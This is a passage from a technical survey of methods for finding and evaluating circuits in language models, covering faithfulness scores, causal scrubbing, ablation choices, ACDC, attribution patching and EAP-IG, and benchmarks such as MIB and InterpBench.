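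Every head passed the minimality test with an effect of at least 1% of the full logit difference, but the effects varied widely. Removing the duplicate-token head L0H1 lowered the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60 when two similar heads were already gone. Removing the backup head L9H0 lowered it only from 0.45 to 0.41, even in the setting chosen for that head. The test also ignores the direction of the change. Removing the third Name Mover, L9H6, raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11 once L9H9 and L10H0 were gone. This counts in favour of including L9H6, although removing a Name Mover would be expected to lower the logit difference.

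For comparison, Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit with half as many heads, leaving out the backup heads, the Negative Name Movers and the three less clear heads. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1, smaller than that of the 26-head circuit. But removing random sets or whole groups of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete, because the full model then did much better than the simpler circuit. The greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

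### Omissions that cancel out

The simpler circuit probably scores so well because its omissions partly cancel out. Leaving out the Negative Name Movers raises the logit difference, and leaving out helpful heads lowers it.

The values Wang and colleagues report for the minimality test show how this can happen. Removing both Negative Name Movers from the 26-head circuit raised its logit difference to 4.07, above the full model's 3.56. Removing the helpful head L5H9 as well lowered it to 3.33, which put the remaining 23 heads within 0.23 of the full model, closer than all 26. By faithfulness alone, dropping three heads the model uses would count as an improvement to the circuit.

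Errors can also cancel between prompts. If the model has a logit difference of 3.5 on each of two prompts and the circuit has 6 on one and 1 on the other, the averages match. KL divergence prevents this cancellation because it is never negative. It also covers every word in the vocabulary, so it might reveal a missing copy-suppression head that affects the predictions for words other than the two names.

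This only partly solves the problem. If two omissions cancel in the logits of the same prompt, the KL divergence is also zero. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that faithfulness scores can rank one circuit above another that does better on a separate test of held-out behaviour, whether the scores use KL divergence or differences in logits or probabilities. Part of the difficulty is that ablating the rest of the model changes the inputs to the circuit's components, so they compute their outputs under conditions unlike those in the intact model.

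### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality concern which components are in a circuit, but not what those components do. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a way to test both together. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small graph of simple facts about the input and matches each fact to a part of the network. If the hypothesis is right, swapping a part's activation between any two inputs for which its fact has the same value should not hurt the network's performance.

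In Redwood Research's example, a network receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D combines the results with an OR. Part C and the third number are irrelevant. The test works backwards from the output:

1. Pick a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7). D should be true for this input.
2. Pick another input at random for which D should also be true, such as (8, 0, 4). Here A should be true and B false.
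3. For A, pick a random input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (9, 1, 2). Keep the 9 and take the other two numbers from a random input, since they should not matter to A. Do the same for B, starting from an input whose second number is 3 or less.
4. Give C a random input.
5. Compute D from the resulting activations, and the network's output from D.

After repeating this many times, the researcher compares the average performance with that of the intact network. A large drop refutes the hypothesis. If A also used the third number, for example, step 3 would scramble that information and the network's answers would get worse. The researcher doesn't have to suspect the third number beforehand, because the method scrambles everything that should be irrelevant if the hypothesis is true.

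Redwood Research prefers to replace a component's activations with ones from random inputs, rather than with zeros or averages, because this keeps the component's usual range of values and removes only the link to the current input. This matches the usual claim that an irrelevant component carries no useful information about the current input, though the network may still need some output from it.

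Passing the test is weaker evidence for a hypothesis than failing is against it. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can't rule out every wrong hypothesis, because it checks only whether the hypothesis groups inputs correctly. If we relabelled A as checking whether the first number is 3 or less, and adjusted D to match, the groups would stay the same, and so would the swaps and the score. The test also can't distinguish between two facts that always coincide in the dataset. A hypothesis so broad that it allows almost no swaps will pass whatever the network does. The final score is an average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

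The method can also require a lot of computation, because it treats every path from input to output separately and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. The path patching that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used on induction heads is a simpler version that does not require an explanation for every component.

### How the details of the ablation change the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices behind any faithfulness score:

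- the size of the units, such as heads or neurons
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections or complete paths
- the replacement value
- whether to treat word positions separately
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

Some of these choices test different claims. Ablating everything outside the circuit in a clean run forces the information to travel through the circuit. Restoring the circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run does not force this, because the restored values can also spread through connections outside the circuit.

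Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect-object circuit, using the percentage of the full logit difference that it recovers.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use values from random three-name sentences instead of averages | Lower, though not clearly so for connections |
| Ignore the word positions specified in the circuit | Lower |
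| Average over more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences that name the repeated person first | Higher than with that person second |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt before averaging | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as connections at particular word positions, but tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections at those positions, which matches the description best, and the median score was well over 100%. So the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, and the original 87% depended partly on how Wang and colleagues ran the test. Ablating whole heads gave the lower score here, but the direction of the difference may depend on the circuit and the measure, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that keeping all of a component's outgoing connections inflates apparent accuracy.

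It matters whether you average before or after dividing, because the denominator, the full model's logit difference, is small on some prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 6 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Dividing the averages gives 2.25/3.25, or 69%. Calculating the percentages first gives 50% and 300%, which average 175%.

Miller and colleagues found scores as extreme as tens of thousands of percent on individual prompts. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that extreme scores on prompts where the full model's value, the denominator, is small are an artefact of the metric, not a sign of a major defect in the circuit. It therefore favours adding up the values across prompts before dividing. Small denominators explain the most extreme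 scores, but they are less convincing as an explanation for the spread among the middle half of the prompts, whose scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points.

Two other circuits were similarly sensitive. One is in a four-layer model that predicts the next argument name in a Python docstring, the text that documents a function. The circuit's score fell sharply when Miller and colleagues restricted it to the word positions its discoverers had specified, which suggests that it also matters at other positions.

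The other circuit recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. When values from another athlete's prompt replaced everything outside the circuit, its accuracy was 0%, compared with 33% for guessing. The other athlete always played a different sport, so the replacement values favored a wrong answer. The researchers who proposed this circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find the full mechanism, so the result does not refute them.

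Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. If a circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, zero ablation is appropriate. If it should explain only the choice between names, replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences is better. This resolves some apparent contradictions between studies, but it also means a faithfulness score has little meaning unless readers know how it was measured. Seth and colleagues respond by reporting several complementary scores, since changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

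### Statistical tests of six circuits

A score of 87% also needs something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria for a good circuit into statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the inputs. The tests allowed anything from 40 to 60%.
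- **Independence:** without the circuit, the rest of the model should have scores unrelated to those of the full model.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out how much an irrelevant connection matters, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit and then removed one of its connections.

They tested two small networks built to run a known program, and four circuits that researchers had found in trained models. One of the four continues repeated sequences in a two-layer model. Another, GPT-2 small's "greater-than" circuit, completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

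| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both networks with a known program | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (repeated sequences) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

It is unclear whether the docstring circuit is minimal. The main results list it as minimal, but according to the appendix, fewer than half of its connections mattered significantly more than irrelevant ones.

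None of the four circuits came close to equivalence with the full model. The indirect-object circuit did best, outscoring the model on 24% of inputs, while the others did so on 3 to 10%. The induction circuit passed the independence test, but this is weak evidence of independence because a circuit passes whenever the test fails to detect dependence. Its measured dependence was 0.001, the same as for two circuits that failed, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the test misses real dependence.

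Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's connections, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues had found that every head in the indirect-object circuit mattered, but their test was less strict. They tested heads and could remove other heads first, whereas Shi and colleagues tested single connections with the rest of the circuit intact. In the example with two parallel chains, the full circuit would fail the stricter test because either chain always makes up for a loss in the other. A complete circuit can therefore fail this test if it includes spare parts.

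Their two more flexible tests compare a circuit with random ones, and all four circuits, though imperfect, did far better than chance. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the induction and docstring circuits did better than random circuits containing 30%. Removing any of the four also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model.

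*MechRL* (2026) recommends a similar comparison when an automated search has optimised a circuit for faithfulness, because the search may have scored well without finding the mechanism. A random circuit of equal size should be unfaithful, and removing the proposed circuit from the full model should destroy the behaviour.

The damage from replacing a circuit's activations is not a reliable measure of the circuit's quality. For the indirect-object and greater-than circuits, Shi and colleagues found that replacing activations throughout the model did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. This fits the measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, in which the heads outside the indirect-object circuit pushed the output towards the wrong name once the circuit was corrupted. Replacing activations throughout the model also removes the effect of those heads.

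### Ordinary sentences on which the circuit fails

An average can also hide a small group of prompts on which a circuit fails completely. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such prompts by pairing each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and measuring the KL divergence between the circuit's and the model's outputs for every pair. The corrupted prompts supplied the replacement values for everything outside the circuit. A second experiment matched the prompts in each pair more closely, so that the two sentences in an indirect-object pair had the same place and object.

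| Circuit | Any pair: average | Any pair: worst | Matched pairs: average | Matched pairs: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The worst result came from "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model's top answer was "Tiffany", but the circuit's was "them". uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that the unmatched pairs are acceptable because the proposed mechanism does not depend on the place or the object. But the circuit was supposed to explain the choice between two names, and answering "them" is a different kind of error from answering "Sean".

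The failures with matched pairs are more serious. In one of these sentences, Stephen and Jacob had fun at a house and Jacob gave a necklace to someone. The model answered "Stephen" and the circuit answered "Jacob", with a logit more than 6 above its next choice. The circuit is supposed to explain how the model avoids this error.

Many of the sentences on which the circuit did worst involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit may become active only in romantic contexts. The ten worst unmatched pairs are weak support for this, because four of them contain the same sentence about a kiss, five share one corrupted sentence, and four involve a basketball. Grouping all the results by object gave better support, because the circuit did especially badly on kisses and necklaces, but it also did badly on some other objects. The dataset has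 only eight objects, so nobody knows how the circuit would do with most others.

The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst unmatched cases, its top answer was the same as the model's. These cases had a simple explanation. The clean prompt had a late year such as 1694, which leaves few valid answers, while the corrupted prompt had a year ending in 01, which allows nearly all of them.

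Random sampling can put an upper bound on how common such failures are, but not on how bad the rarest ones might be. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent samples are enough for the sample's 99.5th percentile to be an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence. The worst 1% of cases could still lie anywhere above the true 99th percentile.

### Checking the results during an experiment

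Researchers often check a score while the experiment is running, stop when it seems convincing, or search for more prompts like those that caused failures. Ordinary confidence intervals do not account for these choices. Someone who checks repeatedly has many chances to stop at a favourable result.

In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) offers intervals that remain valid however often the researcher looks. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard interval around the average of n runs has a margin of

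√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the accepted chance of error. With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.043. To allow for repeated checks, Asiaee divides the 5% among all possible stopping points, giving the nth one a share of 6δ/(π²n²). These shares add up to δ. The margin after 1,000 runs is then about 0.095, so permission to stop at any time makes the interval more than twice as wide. A second method, which adapts to how much the scores vary, needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs to support the same claim.

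Searching for failures needs a different correction, because the average over suspicious cases is not the average over the original population. Asiaee mixes the targeted search with ordinary random sampling and weights each result by its original probability divided by its probability under the mixed sampling. If half the samples come from the targeted search, no weight can exceed 2, so one rare case can't dominate the result. In tests on indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small, the results supported some claims of high fidelity but did not support some apparent differences between methods.

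The guarantee covers only sampling error in the chosen score. For patching experiments, Asiaee's score counts any recovery above 100% as 100%. A circuit that overshoots because it lacks the Negative Name Movers could therefore receive a perfect score with a very narrow interval. Researchers must also decide what score is high enough. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that they set this tolerance before the test, both for preserving the behaviour and for removing unnecessary components.

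## Searching every component automatically and with gradients

When Wang and colleagues traced a circuit in GPT-2 small, they decided at each step which heads to trace back next. An automatic search instead scores every component or edge by the same rule. It can't miss a head just because nobody thought to test it, but it has to test tens of thousands of candidates and use a cut-off to choose among them.

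### Deleting edges one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) turned the backward search into an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The researcher supplies matched prompts and a threshold τ.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save all activations. Start with the whole network as the circuit.
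2. Go to the node closest to the output.
3. Take one edge into that node and replace the value it carries with the corrupted one. Keep all previously deleted edges corrupted too.
4. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's. If it has risen by less than τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
5. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move one node back and repeat until no nodes are left.

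ACDC leaves deleted edges corrupted, so each test depends on the earlier ones. For example, when both inputs to the OR unit, min(a + b, 1), are 1, corrupting a leaves the output at 1, so ACDC deletes that edge. Corrupting b then lowers the output to 0, so ACDC keeps b. ACDC therefore finds one input, determined by the order of the tests, whereas noising the inputs separately would have found neither. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a small transformer built to contain an OR unit.

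ACDC tests each edge once, and each test takes one forward pass (one run of the model over the prompts). GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges if each head's query, key and value count separately. The number of passes grows roughly with the square of the number of components, which is slower than the exponential growth described in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023). On 50 sentences like the one about Mary and John, a run that did not split heads into query, key and value took 8 minutes on one GPU. Some larger runs took several hours.

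That 8-minute run kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. It missed the Negative Name Movers, which appeared only when Conmy and colleagues lowered τ from 0.0575 to about 0.004. At that lower threshold, the search kept 443 edges, including some from heads that the earlier work had not identified. With logit difference as the metric, no threshold recovered the Negative Name Movers, because deleting an edge from one of these heads raises the logit difference, which the algorithm treats as an improvement.

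A circuit that matches a hand-made one may also still fail at the task. For completing Python docstrings, ACDC found a circuit of 34 edges that closely resembled the 37-edge circuit researchers had proposed. The full model had an average logit difference of 0.48 in favour of the right answer. The average was −1.7 for ACDC's circuit and −1.6 for the hand-made one, so both gave a wrong answer a higher logit on average. With a lower threshold, ACDC kept 258 edges and the difference was 0.58.

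### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Patching each component in a separate run becomes impractical for small components in large models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all their effects at once.

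Let M(a) be the metric as a function of one component's activation a, with later components free to respond. If M is roughly a straight line between the clean and corrupted values of a, then

M(corrupted a) ≈ M(clean a) + (corrupted a − clean a) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which M changes with a at the clean value. The estimated patching effect is therefore the difference in activation times the gradient. When a is a vector, we multiply the two coordinate by coordinate and add the results.

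A single backward pass, the same computation that training uses, gives the gradients for all components. Estimating every component's effect for a pair of prompts takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are.

### A flat gradient and a real effect

The straight-line assumption fails when a component has more than enough activation to produce its effect. Suppose the output is min(a, 1), and a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient at a = 3 is 0 because the function is flat there.

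| Method | Calculation | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real patch | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| Gradient at the clean value | 3 × 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at the corrupted value | 3 × 1 | 3 |
| Gradient averaged over the whole path | 3 × 1/3 | 1 |
| Gradient averaged over five points | 3 × 1/5 | 0.6 |

The fourth row is exact because the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path, as a rises from 0 to 1, and 0 for the rest. Adding up a function's rate of change along a path always gives its total change. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced this method, called integrated gradients, to measure how much each part of an input contributes to a network's output. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) uses the same function, written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), to illustrate the problem.

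In practice, researchers average over a few points. With five evenly spaced points ending at the clean value (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3), only the first lies on the slope, so the estimate is 0.6. With ten points, the estimate would be 0.9.

### Scoring edges

Syed and colleagues applied attribution patching to edges. The input to a node is the sum of earlier outputs, so corrupting the edge from u to v changes v's input by the change in u's output. The estimated effect is that change times the gradient at v's input. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores every edge this way and keeps those with the largest absolute scores. The researcher again chooses the size of the circuit. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes a binary search through the ranked edges for the smallest set that reaches a chosen level of performance.

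On two of the three tasks whose circuits researchers had already found by hand, EAP separated the circuit's edges from the rest better than ACDC did. Yet its estimates of patching effects were poor. On the docstring task, they accounted for only 27% of the variance in the real effects and tended to be about twice as large. EAP may have done well because ranking edges requires less accuracy than measuring their effects. The circuits found by hand were also an imperfect standard, as the docstring circuit's score of −1.6 shows. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

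EAP also can't use KL divergence from the clean output as its metric. In the clean run, this divergence is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is zero for every edge.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) addressed both problems by combining EAP with integrated gradients. The method, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the corrupted and clean prompts in five steps, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. Averaging gave the exact effect for min(a, 1), but it isn't guaranteed to do so for each edge here, because the activations inside the model don't necessarily change in a straight line when the embeddings do. A variant that takes more compute blends the activations themselves.

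Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, judging each circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's performance it recovers:

- **Subject-verb agreement:** EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. Many of the heads it chose had no incoming edges in the circuit, so they received only corrupted information. EAP-IG avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer.
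- **Naming a category** (as in "diamonds, and other" followed by "gems"): EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness at 2,000 edges, while EAP was only halfway there. Circuits from real patches did not reach full faithfulness either. Hanna and colleagues warn that EAP-IG may have left out heads that work against the right answer.
- **Indirect objects:** With logit difference as the metric, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6. Real patching quickly passed 0.8.

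EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with real patching effects on every task, higher than EAP's. But when Hanna and colleagues ranked all the edges by the size of their effects, EAP's ranking was closer to the real one. EAP-IG matched the real ranking better only on roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most in a small circuit.

### Components that the estimates miss

An error in a high estimate is easy to correct by running the real patch. Kramár and colleagues recommend doing this routinely, starting with the highest estimates and working down. An important component with a low estimate is harder to find because nobody has a reason to patch it. They identified two common causes of these low estimates.

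One is saturated attention. If a head already gives a position nearly all its attention, small changes to the query or key have almost no effect, as at a = 3 in the example, but a patch can still move the attention elsewhere. Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key, and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

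The other cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1 on the output and an indirect effect of −0.9 through later layers, for a true total of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Self-repair makes this more likely because later components offset much of the direct effect. Kramár and colleagues disrupt the cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

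They call the method with both corrections AtP\*. In Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, it found the most important components with fewer runs than the alternatives they tested. They recommend it mainly for single pairs of prompts. The second correction helps less across many pairs, because cancellations tend to differ between pairs. They are also less sure that gradients work for whole layers, where a patch makes a larger change.

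To check how much the search could have missed, they patch random sets of the low-scoring components. For each component, they compare the average effect of the sets that include it with the average effect of the sets that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper bound on the largest effect among these components. The bound assumes that effects roughly add up, and it covers only ordinary patching effects, so a component would still look unimportant if the model fully compensates for its loss.

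### Measuring and correcting the error

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for the source of the error by adding the next term of the approximation. If δ is the change in activation, then

real effect = gradient × δ + ½ × curvature × δ² + a smaller remainder

where curvature is the rate at which the gradient itself changes. (For a vector, it is a matrix of second derivatives.) Most of the error came from the second term, and specifically from how the rest of the network responded to the patch. Across three families of models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own nonlinear function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%.

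Zhang and Wang conclude that local corrections, including the one for attention in AtP\*, are incomplete. They left AtP\* out of their main comparison because it works with different units, so they have not shown that their own correction finds components that AtP\* misses.

Their correction computes the second term with one extra backward pass. It can also split δ into several steps and correct each one. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects.

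| Model and task | Uncorrected | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too slow |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Too slow |

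The correction works well for indirect objects in GPT-2 and Llama, but in Pythia-410M a single step more than doubled the error. For facts, the estimates remained poor with every method. A single step also can't help with min(a, 1), because the gradient and curvature are both zero at a = 3.

Zhang and Wang use the size of the second term relative to the first as a warning score. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had such large errors.

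In GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated the effect of the previous-token head L4H11 by a factor of 4.4. It ranked the head 27th, while real patching ranked it 7th of all heads, so a researcher who kept the top 20 from attribution patching would have left it out of the circuit. The warning score flagged the head, and the correction moved it up to 12th. Another recent method, Guided-AP, runs a small number of real patches and uses the errors it finds to correct the remaining estimates.

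### Comparing the searches on one benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a benchmark with fixed pairs of prompts for four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. They tested circuit-finding methods on GPT-2 small, three newer models with up to 8 billion parameters, and a model with a known circuit. A public leaderboard scores new methods on prompts that entrants can't see.

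For each circuit, they replace everything outside it with activations from the corrupted prompt and measure faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

Each term is a logit difference. Each method has to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so that the comparison doesn't favour one cut-off. One score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, which is higher for circuits that perform the task well. The other is the area between that curve and 1, which is lower for circuits that match the model. If faithfulness were 0.8 over half the range of sizes and 1.2 over the other half, the first score would be 1.0, as if the circuits matched the model exactly, but the second would be 0.2.

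These are some of the scores for matching the model, where 0 is best:

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Real patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | Too slow |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
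| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | Too much memory |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs is the best method on average. Circuits built from whole components do badly partly because, in this benchmark, including a component adds as much to a circuit's size as including all its outgoing edges.

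Surprisingly, real patching did much worse than its own approximations in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer prompts for real patching because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. Both real patching and its approximations measure each edge with all the others intact, whereas the benchmark corrupts many edges together, so this mismatch doesn't explain why the approximations did better.

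The scores also depend little on circuits small enough for a person to study. The area is calculated on a linear scale, so circuits with 20 to 100% of the edges make up four fifths of it. A method would still score about 0.03, the same as EAP-IG on indirect objects in GPT-2, if its circuits recovered nothing with up to 2% of the edges and everything with 5% or more.

Zhang and Wang report that their second-order correction improves scores on this benchmark too.

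### Learning which components to keep

A learned mask accounts for how components work together. Each component or edge gets a number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps its clean activation, 0 inserts the corrupted one and values in between blend the two. Training adjusts all these numbers at once to make the circuit match the full model, with a penalty for each part it keeps. Afterwards, the researcher rounds each number to 0 or 1.

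This reward favors circuits that leave out redundant parts, such as the second input of an OR unit. In Conmy and colleagues' test, mask learning found only one of the two inputs and also included several unnecessary nodes.

Another option is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different sets of components, receives a score for each circuit, and learns to choose circuits that score higher. It doesn't need the gradient of the score, so the score can include quantities that are hard to differentiate, such as the number of components. Like a learned mask, it can produce a circuit that scores well without being the mechanism, so its results need the random-circuit and removal checks that *MechRL* recommends.

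### What a high score means after thousands of tests

A researcher who patches one head to test a specific prediction has a reason to expect an effect, but in a search, some components will have the largest measured effects whether or not any of them matters. Suppose 1,000 components have no average effect on a task, and measuring each on a sample of prompts gives a typical random error of 0.02. The largest measured effect will be about 0.065, more than three times the typical error. That component had this effect on the sampled prompts, but its expected effect on new prompts is zero.

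Selection also exaggerates the effects of components that do matter, because a component is more likely to pass the cut-off if its effect happens to be larger on the chosen prompts. Researchers should therefore measure the selected components again on prompts not used in the search. If the search used gradients, they should take the new measurements by actually patching the components.

A threshold for single edges also doesn't limit the total increase in KL divergence. ACDC can delete thousands of edges that each raise it by slightly less than τ, and these increases add up, so the finished circuit needs its own test of faithfulness.

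Conmy and colleagues tested whether their searches would find a circuit where there was none. They took a small model that continues repeated sequences, scrambled the weights within each layer so that it lost this ability, and searched it for circuits that reproduced the original model's output. All the methods did much better on the intact model, but mask learning and an older gradient-based ranking also had some success on the scrambled one, particularly with zero ablation. Some of what these methods find in an ordinary model may therefore come from the search itself.

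The cut-off can also select components that don't respond to the input. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied how seven models choose between one, two, three or four closing parentheses in a line of code. It used each head's or neuron's direct contribution to the logits, rather than patching, to determine which of the four options that component favoured. In CodeLlama-7b, 852 neurons favoured the correct option at least 70% of the time on exactly one of the four versions of the task, but only six did so on two versions and none on three. A neuron that favours a single parenthesis on every prompt would be correct every time on the version that needs one, without responding to the code.

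## Tests on networks whose circuit is known in advance

Circuits that people found by hand are an unreliable standard for checking a circuit search. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, re-examined L2H6, a head in Pythia-160M that earlier work on the names task had labelled a previous-token head. On 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. If a search leaves out such a head, it is unclear whether the search or the label is wrong. Some researchers therefore build networks around a circuit they have chosen.

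### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduces a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to transformer layers. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. A select-aggregate operation chooses a set of positions and averages their values, as an attention head does.

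One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

is_x = 1 if the token is "x", otherwise 0

frac_prevs = the average of is_x over this position and all earlier ones

For the input "xacx", is_x is 1, 0, 0, 1 and frac_prevs is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with one node per operation.
2. List the values each node could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are limited.
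3. Translate each node into an MLP block or an attention block.
4. Assign the blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own directions in the residual stream and stack the blocks.
6. Fill in the weight matrices.

The compiled "x" program has a residual stream of 14 coordinates, 12 for the input and one for each of its two variables. One MLP layer computes is_x, and one attention head then computes the fraction. The network's other two layers do nothing, so any circuit that includes them is wrong.

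Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC, their edge-deleting search, on two compiled programs. It did poorly when it replaced activations with ones from a corrupted prompt, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. A likely reason is that unused parts of a compiled network output exactly zero, so zeroing them changes nothing. Corrupted activations can't reveal a connection that carries the same value on the original and corrupted prompts. Zero ablation is usually the less reliable choice in trained models, so this success may be due more to the properties of compiled networks than to ACDC.

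### Training a network to follow a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) aimed to create more realistic networks with known circuits. They matched each component of a compiled network to a component of a new, larger network, which they then trained. At each training step, they patched a matching component in both networks, replacing its activation on one input with its activation on another, and penalised any difference between the two networks' outputs.

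The existing method, interchange intervention training, doesn't constrain components outside the intended circuit. Suppose one component should compute 3x + 2, but two components outside the circuit also add x and −x to the output. These two cancel, so the output is right, even when we patch the intended component. But if we patch only the component that adds x, from a run with x = 4 into a run with x = 1, the output changes from 5 to 5 + 4 − 1 = 8.

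Gupta and colleagues therefore also patched the leftover components during training and penalised any change in the answer. They trained the main networks until every patch on the validation data gave the intended result. The benchmark contains 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one based on a simplified version of the Mary and John circuit.

When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with those from other inputs or with averages, only components in the circuit affected the answer. When they used zeros, some components outside the circuit did too. They acknowledge that the intended circuits may therefore not be entirely correct. The training allows a component outside the circuit to supply a constant, as the support neuron s does, and zero ablation would remove that constant.

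### False positives and misses

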